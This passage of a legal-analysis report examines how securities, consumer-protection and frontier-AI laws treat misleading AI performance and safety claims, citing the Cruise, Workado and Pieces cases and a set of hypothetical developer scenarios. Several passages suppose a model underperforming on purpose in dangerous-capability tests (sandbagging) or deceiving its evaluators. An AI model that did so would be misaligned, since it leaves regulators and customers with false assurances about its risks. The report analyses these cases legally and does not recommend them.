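"Level 4" was different because the Society of Automotive Engineers had published a technical definition of it. A Level 4 system must do all of the driving within the conditions it was designed for, and when it can't continue, it must bring itself to a stop in a way that reduces the risk of a crash. The investors alleged that Cruise's cars often stalled in traffic and blocked emergency vehicles, and that remote workers directed the cars 2–4% of the time. Kumar held that either problem, if proved, could mean that the cars weren't Level 4.

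The investors also alleged that workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles, which sounds like much more help than 2–4% of the time. Both figures could be right. A car averaging 12 miles an hour takes 20 minutes to cover 4 miles. If a worker helps it for 36 seconds of those 20 minutes, it gets help 3% of the time. A company that wanted to make its cars sound independent could truthfully publish only the percentage.

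The ruling on "Level 4" could matter to AI developers whose safety policies define levels of dangerous capability. The claim that a model "lacks advanced cyber capability" is vague, but investors can check the claim that it is "below level 2" against the company's published definition of that level. Precise definitions therefore increase a developer's legal risk, although they also make its reports more useful.

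The investors described many cases of erratic driving by Cruise cars, but gave no figures for how often people drive just as badly. Their challenge to the claim that the cars were safer than human drivers failed for that reason. An investor who challenges a claim that a model outperforms human experts would likewise need evidence about the experts as well as the model.

#### Which executives knew

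Dan Ammann, Cruise's chief executive until late 2021, had told investors that the cars operated with "the human out of the loop". Kumar found that a reasonable investor could take this to mean no human input at all, but later in the same ruling dismissed the claims because the investors hadn't adequately alleged that Ammann knew how often remote workers intervened. Alston & Bird (2025), another law firm, report the finding but incorrectly say that the court declined to dismiss the claims.

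The "Level 4" claims went ahead against Gil West, Cruise's chief operating officer, and Kyle Vogt, who succeeded Ammann. According to the complaint, both received monthly reports with statistics on remote interventions, as well as safety assessments describing the cars' failures. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, chaired Cruise's board and received quarterly updates on how the technology was working. Kumar held that this wasn't enough, because nothing showed that Barra had seen the facts that contradicted the "Level 4" claims.

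This approach could encourage executives to avoid detailed test results, since those who read them are easier to sue. The recklessness standard partly guards against this because it covers refusing to investigate obvious warning signs. An executive who had heard that a model did far better in a second trial couldn't safely refuse to look at the result. But an executive who had heard nothing would be much harder to hold liable for fraud.

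#### The shortened video

The suit also alleges a half-truth that is easier to recognize. After the crash, Cruise allegedly gave journalists a video that ended before the car dragged the pedestrian, along with talking points stating that the car had stopped immediately after hitting her. The footage was real and the car had stopped, but it then moved again. Quinn Emanuel's later internal investigation for Cruise found that Vogt knew about the dragging and had insisted on approving anything the company released. Kumar let the claims over these statements proceed against Vogt and Cruise.

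Investors could compare what Cruise told the public with what regulators knew. Cruise had disclosed the dragging to some regulators while withholding the full video from others, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles had found that the cars posed an "unreasonable risk to public safety". The investors also used complaints people had sent to the department. Regulatory records can help investors find the missing fact, which is their main problem in a half-truth case. Investors could eventually make the same use of the reports that AI developers must now give state regulators.

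GM itself is no longer a defendant. Its lawyers at Paul, Weiss announced in *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026) that Kumar had dismissed the remaining claims against the company and its executives in February 2026. Those claims concerned statements that Cruise was ready to run a revenue-generating taxi business, and Kumar accepted that GM hadn't made the statements. In late May, the investors asked her to let them represent all affected shareholders, according to Law360's *Shamoon, et al v. General Motors Company et al* (2026).

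### Why other suits fail

Scienter can depend heavily on documents. In *Lamontagne v. Tesla*, which a California federal court dismissed in 2024, investors alleged that Elon Musk had falsely represented that Tesla's cars could drive without intervention. Kumar explains in the GM ruling that the Tesla investors hadn't identified any documents Musk had seen that showed the software couldn't do this, whereas the investors in the Cruise case could point to specific reports and databases. Investors in Variant B would similarly need evidence that the executives responsible for the report had seen the 45% result.

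The Tesla court also held that safety problems with the software didn't by themselves make it false to call the technology safer than ordinary human driving. Kumar cited that reasoning when she dismissed the same kind of claim against Cruise and GM.

Investors face two other common defenses. The first is puffery, praise too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. A GM executive's reference to Cruise's "terrific technology" is a typical example, and a developer's description of its model as "powerful" would be another. A score of 12 out of 100 isn't puffery because anyone with the records can check it.

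The second defense protects predictions. Under a 1995 federal law, a company usually isn't liable to private investors for a forward-looking statement that comes with meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without such warnings, investors have to prove that the speaker knew the prediction was false. GM's forecast that Cruise could have $50 billion in annual revenue by the end of the decade is the kind of statement this law covers, although Kumar decided the case on other grounds. The law doesn't protect claims about what a product can do now, and it doesn't apply to initial public offerings.

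A developer could therefore predict fairly safely that its next model will make few mistakes, provided it explains the risks, but if it makes the same claim about its current model, a court may ask what the claim is based on.

### Enforcement in late 2026

The SEC filed 348 enforcement actions in the year to September 2026, down from 456 the year before and 583 the year before that, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). The money the SEC obtained through court and agency orders fell to about $1.1 billion. These totals cover every kind of case, so they don't show whether the SEC has become less interested in AI.

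Prentice (2026), in *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*, reported on October 30 that the SEC was examining AI companies' disclosures as investors worried about a possible bubble. David Woodcock, who became the agency's enforcement director in May 2026, said his main concern was "accurate disclosures about material information". The worries Prentice describes are about spending and circular deals between companies, and the report doesn't mention benchmark scores.

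According to WilmerHale, Woodcock's priorities include fraud, harm to ordinary investors and charges against individuals. The case against Saniger fits them well. A careless half-truth like Presto's fits less well, and the SEC settled that case six days before the change of administration in January 2025. But WilmerHale also expects a more assertive enforcement division, and in February 2025 the SEC created a unit whose work includes fraud involving AI, so a developer would be unwise to assume that the agency will pursue only outright lies.

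The SEC could adopt more detailed disclosure rules. In December 2025, its Investor Advisory Committee recommended that companies define what they mean by "artificial intelligence", disclose how their boards oversee it and report its material effects on the business. The SEC doesn't have to follow this advice. If it did, investors still wouldn't learn from those disclosures how much effort a developer had put into testing a model.

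Anthropic's prospectus for its November 2026 share offering claims that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40%. To judge that claim, an investor would need to know which customers and tasks Anthropic compared, and whether the costs included failed attempts. If the figure turned out to be materially misleading, buyers could sue under section 11 without proving that Anthropic knew it was misleading.

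The prospectus's warning about catastrophic or existential risks is too broad to give investors much information about any particular model. As in *Matrixx*, a general warning might not protect the company if the company knew about a serious problem and left it out.

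## FTC and state actions over AI performance claims

Securities law protects investors. A company that makes the same claims to its customers must also obey consumer protection law, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the state attorneys general enforce. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Customers can't sue under it, but many states have similar laws that let them sue.

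### The deception test

The FTC still applies the test for deception that it set out in a policy statement (FTC, 1983). A company's representation or omission violates the law if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone was actually misled.

If a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one, even if only a significant minority of consumers would read it that way. Sellers are not responsible for unreasonable readings, such as the FTC's example of a customer who believes that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. When a company addresses a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand the claim. A developer that lawfully sends "12 of 100 at 2.5 million tokens" to security engineers could therefore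 deceive small businesses by sending them the same words.

The FTC judges an advertisement by its net impression, considering "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". Accurate details in the text may not correct a misleading headline, because many people read only the headline. Litton Industries, for example, advertised a survey of service technicians and disclosed in fine print that it had surveyed only agencies authorized by Litton. The FTC found the disclosure inadequate because the headline had misdescribed who took part. It accepted fine print for a less important qualification in the same advertisements.

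The developer in Variant C, which put the token cap in an appendix, would fare worse under this approach than under securities law. Courts expect investors to read the whole document, but the FTC assumes that many consumers won't. If the cap could change a customer's view of the product, it belongs next to the score.

Omissions count as deceptive when they make a claim misleading or leave buyers with a reasonable but false expectation about the product. The FTC says that an omission isn't deceptive merely because the missing information would have helped consumers. But it holds that offering a product for sale implies that the product is fit for its purpose, so a seller who says nothing about a serious defect can deceive buyers without making any specific statement.

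### Substantiation and honest mistakes

A company also needs evidence for an objective claim before making it. The FTC explains in its policy on advertising substantiation that such a claim implies the advertiser has a reasonable basis for it. An advertiser without one misleads consumers about the evidence, even if the claim is true. The rule comes from the FTC's 1972 *Pfizer* decision. As *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test* recounts, the agency warned that an unsupported claim would be unlawful "[w]hether or not" it was true.

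The amount of evidence an advertiser needs depends on the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field consider reasonable. An advertiser that writes "tests prove" must have at least the level of support it claims. Evidence gathered later doesn't excuse the original failure, although the FTC often won't bring a case if that evidence proves the claim true.

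The deception test does not require intent. This matters most for an honest but careless report. If the developer in Variant B overlooked its 45% result, it probably lacks the scienter that securities fraud requires, but the FTC could still find that it deceived customers. Intent is still useful as evidence. For example, if a company meant readers to draw a particular inference, the FTC presumes that the inference was reasonable.

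The company's state of mind can also affect the remedy. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the FTC could not recover customers' money through the court procedure it usually used. To get refunds for most deceptive advertising, the FTC must now prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A careless developer is therefore more likely to face an order about its future claims than to pay refunds.

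### Workado's 98% accuracy claim

The FTC's 2025 case against Workado shows how an advertiser can base a deceptive claim on a sound test result. Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, sold a tool meant to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. It advertised the tool as 98% or 98.3% accurate on writing from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. From September 2023 to August 2024, unlimited use cost $49 a month. Most of the intended customers were marketers and other writers who wanted to know whether their text would look machine-written.

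According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado neither built nor tested the underlying model. It took the model from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, where two Norwegian students had published it as part of a bachelor's thesis. The students trained it on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. They called it an "academic detector", which indicated its intended use.

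The students' result was good for that purpose. Sivesind and Winje report in *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models* that the model classified 98.2% of abstracts correctly, almost exactly Workado's figure. They also tested it on non-academic text and published those results, which were much worse.

| Type of text | AI-written texts the model caught | All texts it classified correctly |
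|---|---|---|
| Research abstracts | 99.7% | 98.2% |
| Non-academic text | 53.2% | 74.5% at best |

Unlike the students' test, Workado's advertisement covered marketing copy and blog posts, which could come from several AI systems instead of one. Nobody had checked whether the model still worked under those conditions. The FTC charged Workado with making a false, misleading or unsubstantiated accuracy claim. Workado had also advertised that the tool was trained on blog posts and Wikipedia, which the FTC said was untrue, but the formal charge concerned only the accuracy claim.

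An older FTC case involved the same kind of error. J.B. Williams sold a remedy that worked only for the small minority of tired people whose tiredness was caused by a lack of iron. The FTC held that buyers needed to know this. Workado's customers likewise needed to know that the 98% figure applied to a kind of writing few of them would submit.

The FTC made a smaller mistake of its own when its press release said that the tool's "accuracy rate on general-purpose content was just 53 percent". In the complaint, 53.2% is the share of AI-written texts the model detected, while its best overall accuracy on a mixture of human and AI writing was 74.5%. If both figures came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model correctly recognized about 96% of the human texts, and most of its errors were AI texts it missed.

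The 53% figure is the right one for a marketer who submits only AI-written copy to see whether it will be caught, while a teacher worried about false accusations would care more about the 96% figure. Workado's claim was far too high in either case, but a regulator can also mislead readers by mislabeling a correct number.

#### What Workado has to do now

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued in August 2025, does not require the company to pay anything. For 20 years, Workado may not make claims about how well its tools detect AI content unless it has competent and reliable evidence. It also had to email its subscribers about the settlement.

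The recordkeeping rules are unusually specific about testing. Workado must keep its test data, its reasons for choosing its methods and measures, and its explanation of why the data suit how customers will use the product. It must also keep any test that contradicts or qualifies its claims. Under such an order, the developer in Variant B would have to preserve the 45% trial and give it to the FTC on request, but would not have to publish it.

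The final order gives customers less information than the FTC first proposed. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) described a requirement that Workado post a summary of its evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order omits this requirement, although one of its definitions still refers to it. Two advocacy groups also asked the FTC to require independent testing. The FTC refused, saying the ban on unsupported claims was enough. The order therefore makes it easier for the FTC to check Workado's next accuracy claim, but customers still have to take the company's word for it.

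### Settings, training data and definitions

An accuracy claim can also mislead when the result depends on a setting. Evolv Technologies sold AI security scanners that it said could detect weapons while ignoring harmless belongings. In November 2024, the FTC alleged that a scanner had missed a seven-inch knife that was later used to stab a student. After school officials raised the sensitivity, the false alarm rate reached 50%. The settlement prohibited Evolv from misrepresenting what its scanners could do and let some schools cancel their contracts.

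Raising the sensitivity of any scanner of this kind reduces missed weapons but increases false alarms. A seller could measure detection at high sensitivity and false alarms at low sensitivity, then report both results correctly, even though no school could get both at once. Developers can create the same problem by publishing a model's accuracy at its slowest setting next to its price at its fastest.

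In December 2024, the FTC brought a case against IntelliVision over claims about its facial recognition software. The company said the software was among the most accurate on the market and free of racial and gender bias. The FTC alleged that IntelliVision lacked evidence for these claims, and that at least 100 other algorithms had done better in tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory. IntelliVision also said it had trained the software on millions of faces. According to the FTC, it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variations of those images. Counting every variation might bring the total into the millions, but buyers would expect millions of different people.

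#### Pieces Technologies

State attorneys general can bring similar cases. In September 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI drafts summaries of patients' records for hospital staff. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that at least four major Texas hospitals used the product. Pieces advertised low rates of hallucinations, which are false or misleading statements by an AI. It claimed a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which is the same as 0.001%. Texas alleged that the figures were probably inaccurate.

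Neither figure means much until someone specifies which errors are severe, who looks for them and what the 100,000 refers to. Pieces said it had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. If the rate applies to whole summaries, fewer than 54 of those 5.4 million would contain a severe error. If it applies to individual statements, and each summary has 50, there could be up to 2,700 severe errors.

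Such a low rate is also hard to prove. A tester would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to show, at the usual 95% confidence level, that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. An automatic checker could review that many, but the company would need to know how often the checker misses errors.

According to the State AG Report, the settlement requires Pieces to disclose any known risk of error, what its metrics mean and how it calculates them. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* adds that the company can have an independent auditor substantiate the metrics instead of disclosing what they mean. A definition lets a hospital judge whether a metric covers the errors it cares about, while an audit gives more assurance that the number is right.

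Pieces denied wrongdoing and told the HIPAA Journal that it had accurately reported its hallucination rate. It also said that the agreement lasts five years but that Texas can end it after one. No court tested the figures, so the case is better evidence of what a regulator wants companies to disclose than of how often the product made mistakes.

### The FTC's change of course

The FTC under Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman in January 2025, has been less willing to hold AI companies responsible for what their customers do. In 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, whose AI writing service could generate product reviews, of giving people the means to post fake ones. Rytr agreed to stop offering a review-writing service. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented.

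In December 2025, the FTC canceled that agreement in its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, after President Trump directed the agency in his AI Action Plan to review orders that burdened AI innovation. The FTC reasoned that the original complaint had not described a violation, because the tool had legitimate uses and the complaint didn't allege that anyone had published a fake review written with it, or that Rytr knew of customers using the reviews unlawfully.

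This reversal doesn't weaken the rules on performance claims, because the FTC had not accused Rytr of exaggerating what its product could do. In the same order, the FTC says it will continue to hold companies accountable when they "deceive consumers about the capabilities of their generative AI", and cites DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. The FTC under Ferguson also finished the Workado case.

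The FTC continued to pursue cases over AI marketing in 2026, including those against Growth Cave, Air AI and Cox Media Group (CMG). Air AI sold small businesses a conversational system that was supposed to replace sales staff, and the FTC's 2025 complaint accused it of false promises about earnings and refunds. Growth Cave sold business opportunities with promises of largely automated income. CMG advertised a service that supposedly used AI to target ads based on conversations near people's devices. These cases give little guidance on how the FTC would treat a real test reported without a needed qualification.

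Companies may also be liable for what their AI does after the sale. In October 2026, Zweifel-Keegan wrote in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that consumer protection liability extends to the actions of autonomous agents.

#### The proposed statement on suppressed accuracy

On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement about AI companies that alter their models' answers. The FTC (2026) voted 2–0 to ask for public comments by July 31, and it appears to have issued no final version by early December. Even a final version would only explain how the FTC interprets the law, and courts could disagree.

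According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), the FTC argues in its proposal that AI companies have told customers in their marketing, explicitly or by implication, that their products give the best answer they can within technical and resource limits. A company that secretly steers a model away from that answer to serve another goal would therefore deceive its users by not disclosing that goal.

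Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* explains that the company's reason for steering makes no difference, whether it is responding to public pressure, promoting its own political views or complying with a state law. Ordinary hallucinations alone are not enough, because the company hasn't deliberately redirected the model. The FTC singles out Colorado's AI law, which it says appears to force companies to change their models' output for ideological reasons. The agency argues that federal law overrides such laws where they conflict.

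Critics doubt that the FTC can apply this standard consistently. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) argues that the agency misunderstands how companies build AI systems, because a model has no natural, accurate state before its developer shapes it. Developers decide throughout training which answers to reward. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF's *Comments* (2026) object that the proposal threatens free speech and exceeds the FTC's authority.

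ZwillGen's criticism is strong for political and social questions, where people disagree about which answer is accurate, but weaker for tasks with checkable answers. If a developer trains a model to repair software and then secretly trains it to do the job badly, its earlier performance provides a baseline. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) expects the agency to focus on whether developers are open about their systems' goals, which is easier to judge than whether a model is neutral.

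### When an advertisement says that tests prove a claim

The Lanham Act, a federal law on trademarks and false advertising, gives business buyers some indirect protection. Buyers can't sue under it, but their suppliers' competitors can if false or misleading advertising reduces their sales or harms their reputation.

Normally, the competitor has to prove that the advertised claim is false. If the advertisement says or clearly implies that tests prove the claim, the competitor can win by showing that the tests don't support it, for example because they are unreliable or because they measure something else. The competitor doesn't have to run a better test or show that its own product is superior.

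*Castrol v. Quaker State* (1992) is a leading example. Quaker State advertised that tests proved its motor oil protected engines better at startup. A test had found that the oil reached parts of the engine sooner than rival oils. But oil left over from the last drive was already protecting those parts, so faster flow didn't establish better protection. A federal appeals court upheld an order against the advertising.

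Suppose a developer advertises that "tests prove our model repairs more software faults than any rival", but it gave its own model 30 million tokens per task and a rival's model 1 million. The rival could challenge the comparison without proving which model is better. It could also object if the developer had tested an experimental version that customers can't buy, as Meta did with Llama 4.

A benchmark score published alone is harder to challenge, because it can be literally true even if buyers infer too much from it. When a claim is true but misleading, courts usually want evidence of how buyers understood it, often from a survey. Developers who publish only the score are therefore safer from competitors' lawsuits than those who add a conclusion the test can't support.

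The courts also give scientific publications more freedom than advertisements. In *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), a federal appeals court held that an article's scientific conclusions on a disputed question were not grounds for a false advertising claim if its data were genuine and it described its methods accurately. A company could also distribute excerpts, as long as they didn't mislead readers about the article's conclusions. A developer might make the same argument for a technical report that explains its tests fully, but would have trouble extending it to a summary that omits the token cap, like the one in Variant D.

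### Misleading omissions in the EU and UK

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has a broader rule on omissions in sales to consumers. A business may not leave out material information that an average consumer needs for an informed decision if the omission is likely to change that decision. Hiding the information or presenting it unclearly also counts as an omission, although authorities take account of limited space. Authorities can also treat factually correct information as misleading because of its overall presentation, require a business to substantiate its claims, and stop a practice without proving intent or negligence. The UK has similar rules in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which lets the Competition and Markets Authority fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. In both the EU and the UK, separate and narrower rules cover misleading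 advertising to businesses, so a company buying an AI system for its staff usually can't rely on the broader rule on omissions.

### Reports that understate capability

All the performance cases described above involve sellers who claimed too much. Reporting a low score on a dangerous task can also claim too much, by exaggerating how safe the product is. If the developer in the invented case tells customers that its model "lacks advanced cyber capability", a business might let the model run on its network with little supervision. The FTC treats information about safety as material, and it doesn't require the information to affect a purchase. In one case, Volkswagen allegedly gave owners inaccurate instructions for fitting an oil filter. A customer's decision about how closely to supervise a model would similarly concern how to use the product, not whether to buy it.

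The substantiation rule is particularly useful in Variant A, where nobody tried a larger token budget, because the FTC wouldn't have to prove that the model could do better than 12 out of 100. It could argue that a single attempt with a small token budget was not a reasonable basis for the conclusion, since a false claim could do serious harm and a larger test would have cost little. The developer's best answer would be to narrow the claim to what it had tested.

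Adding "we believe" to a claim would protect a developer less from the FTC than it does under securities law. The FTC generally treats an expert's opinion as a statement of fact, and a developer is an expert on its own model. In Variant E, where the model underperformed on purpose without the developer's knowledge, a flat claim that the model lacked the ability could therefore be deceptive even after honest and careful testing. The FTC would have little reason to spend resources on such a developer unless the developer kept repeating the claim after learning the truth.

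The proposed statement on suppressed accuracy could apply to a developer that secretly trained its model to do badly at hacking tasks. Customers who used the model to check their own networks would get worse answers than they had reason to expect, and a safety motive would not excuse the secrecy. An open refusal is different because the customer can see that the model declined to help.

The Lanham Act covers claims about a competitor's product as well as the seller's own. If a developer tests a rival's model with poor tools and advertises that tests prove it is weak, the advertisement understates the model's capability and harms the rival's sales. The rival has the money to sue and the expertise to repeat the test properly.

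These rules offer much less to people who never buy the product. If a developer sends a misleading report only to a regulator, the report is unlikely to affect a consumer's decision. It is also unlikely to have affected any decision by a hospital whose records are stolen by a hacker using the developer's model. The FTC could call the developer's conduct unfair instead of deceptive, but it would have to show substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that benefits didn't outweigh. When the FTC set aside the Rytr order, it refused to treat an AI tool as unlawful merely because someone might misuse it. A developer whose model was better at hacking than its report suggested would rely on the same reasoning.

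## What frontier developers must tell regulators

Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require developers of the most capable models, often called frontier models, to report on the models' dangers. California and New York mainly regulate what a developer says about its tests, while the EU also regulates how well it tests. A developer that truthfully reports a low score from a poor test can therefore comply with California law but breach EU law.

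### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

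A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and must then follow that framework. It must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. Every frontier developer has to include basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk under the framework
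- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part
- anything else it did to comply with the framework.

A system card that contains this information is enough.

Nothing on the list refers to token budgets, tools or numbers of attempts. SB 53 encourages but doesn't require developers to match the industry's best practices in these reports. The developer in the invented case could therefore report "12 of 100" without mentioning the cap and still meet the reporting duty, unless its own framework promised more. This gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, because a promise of thorough elicitation in a framework becomes legally binding.

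Developers may redact their reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A developer that thought its 45% result too sensitive to publish could redact it under this rule, and readers would at least know that something was missing.

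Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request.

#### The ban on misleading statements

SB 53 prohibits any frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models, or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban also covers statements outside the mandatory reports, so it could apply to a blog post or a prospectus.

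Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that misleads the public breaks the law but faces no fine under SB 53.

The definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape its developer's or user's control, or commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A break-in in which a criminal closely directs the model may therefore fall outside the definition.

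The score in the invented case is still relevant, because the model worked through the hacking tasks on its own. The developer could argue that "lacks advanced cyber capability" describes a skill and not a catastrophic risk, though that argument would be weak if the sentence appeared in the report's assessment of catastrophic risk.

### How much the good-faith exception excuses

SB 53 makes an exception for a statement made in good faith only if it was also "reasonable under the circumstances". This makes it stricter than the rule on securities fraud, which doesn't cover mere carelessness, but more lenient than section 11, under which a company can be liable for an innocent mistake.

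A California State Assembly committee analysis lists the exception among the amendments that narrowed the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million. One argument for such an exception is that developers would otherwise be afraid to publish honest judgments. This argument is weaker here than in securities law because a large developer can't avoid the risk by publishing nothing, though it is more persuasive for details that a developer volunteers.

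In Variant A, where nobody tried a larger budget, the developer acted in good faith, and the dispute would be about whether its statement was reasonable. By late 2026, a company with $500 million in revenue would struggle to explain why it hadn't paid for a larger test before announcing that its model lacked a dangerous ability. If the developer had reported the score and the budget cap, and said that it had not tested larger budgets, it would have made no misleading statement and would not need the exception, because SB 53 doesn't punish the weak test itself.

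A developer that deliberately hid the 45% result, as in Variant B, can't claim good faith. It may also have failed to summarize its results fully. It could reply that the trial was an informal experiment and that SB 53 requires summaries only of assessments conducted under the framework. That might excuse omitting the trial from the summary, but not the misleading conclusion.

If the developer overlooked the trial, the outcome would depend on how it kept its records. Losing one file in a well-run system might be a reasonable mistake, but having no system for collecting the results of dangerous-capability tests would be much harder to defend.

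The state is also more likely than outside investors to learn about a hidden trial, because SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage these risks if they report a violation to the attorney general.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. The act applies to models that developers build, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. Its computing threshold is the same as California's, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher, and so is its revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the original amounts.

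*New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, by lawyers at Cooley (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026), describes the two sets of documents the law requires. Developers must publish a safety framework, which they must review every year, and a transparency report by the time of release. They must also send the state confidential summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (California allows 15 days), or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must not make materially false or misleading statements to the state.

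The original version of the act would have treated the variants differently. It prohibited developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements "or omissions", according to the National Law Review. Hiding the 45% result would clearly have violated it. The developer in Variant A, and the one that overlooked its trial, would probably not have violated it because they didn't know anything was wrong.

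The final version is closer to California's. Pao and colleagues describe its ban without mentioning a knowledge requirement or a good-faith exception. If it has neither, a careless developer in Variant A could be liable for its conclusion even if the developer sincerely believed it. If it has an exception like California's, liability would again depend on whether the developer should have tested further.

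New York could settle part of this question by regulation, because the act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules. If that power extends to the contents of the reports, the office could require developers to state the token budget, the tools and the number of attempts used to get each score.

### The EU's duty to test properly

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate these models with methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, so they must run a good test as well as report it truthfully.

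These duties began on August 2, 2025, but the European Commission could not fine developers for breaking them until August 2, 2026. For models already on the market in August 2025, developers have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds include breaking the Act's rules on these models and supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in response to a Commission request. The developer must have acted intentionally or negligently. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum is €900 million, so a European fine could be hundreds of times larger than a Californian penalty for a single violation. The Commission can also demand access to a model and evaluate it itself.

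#### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how developers can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign, such as Meta, must show in some other way that they comply.

The Code's Safety and Security chapter addresses most of the problems in the invented case. Developers who sign it agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation that minimizes the risk of drawing out too little of the model's ability and the risk of being deceived by the model during the test, such as by sandbagging. The Code suggests fine-tuning the model and varying the computing budget, scaffold and tools. At a minimum, testers must match the elicitation abilities of people who might realistically misuse the model and the way customers are likely to use it. The Code therefore specifies whose setups belong on the list L in the definition of the elicitation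 gap.

Developers must also give their evaluation teams enough computing power for long runs and repeats. In their report to the Commission's AI Office, they must explain how they elicited the model's abilities and compare its scores under different test settings. The Code lists offensive hacking as a systemic risk whether or not a human directs it, so it covers hacking directed by a criminal, which California's definition might not.

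A developer that had signed the Code would therefore probably break its commitments in Variant A, because a criminal could afford more than a single attempt with 2.5 million tokens. Disclosing the cap would make the report more honest, but the test would still be inadequate. The developer's best defense would be that other evidence, such as a harder test with a larger budget, had already ruled out the danger.

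In Variant B, the missing result is the kind of comparison between settings that the report should contain. Hiding it would be an intentional breach, and overlooking it could be a negligent one.

#### Models below the threshold

A strict testing rule doesn't help if it doesn't apply to the model. Caparelli Piochi points out in *The Inference Gap* that training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do with a large compute budget after release. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 after training with about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which is about a third of the EU's threshold and less than a twentieth of California's.

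Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for each call to the model, and run their dangerous-capability tests at that budget. This would improve on a low fixed cap, but it wouldn't limit the total reasoning used on a task, because, as Caparelli Piochi notes, an AI agent may make hundreds of calls to complete one task. A regulator would need to specify a budget for the entire attempt, as AISI does.

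#### The three laws compared

The verdicts below are analysis, not settled law. They assume that a large developer released the model, that the developer's conclusion about hacking was false, and that the report didn't mention the cap. The EU verdicts also assume that the developer had signed the Code.

| Law | A: nobody tried a larger budget | B: the developer hid the 45% result | B: the developer overlooked the 45% result |
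|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Perhaps a breach, if the conclusion was unreasonable | Breach | Perhaps a breach, depending on its record-keeping |
| New York, RAISE Act | Perhaps a breach, depending on the weight given to good faith | Breach | Perhaps a breach, for the same reason |
| EU, AI Act and Code | Probably a breach, because the test was inadequate | Breach | Probably a breach, if the developer was negligent |

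### Complaints and lawsuits so far

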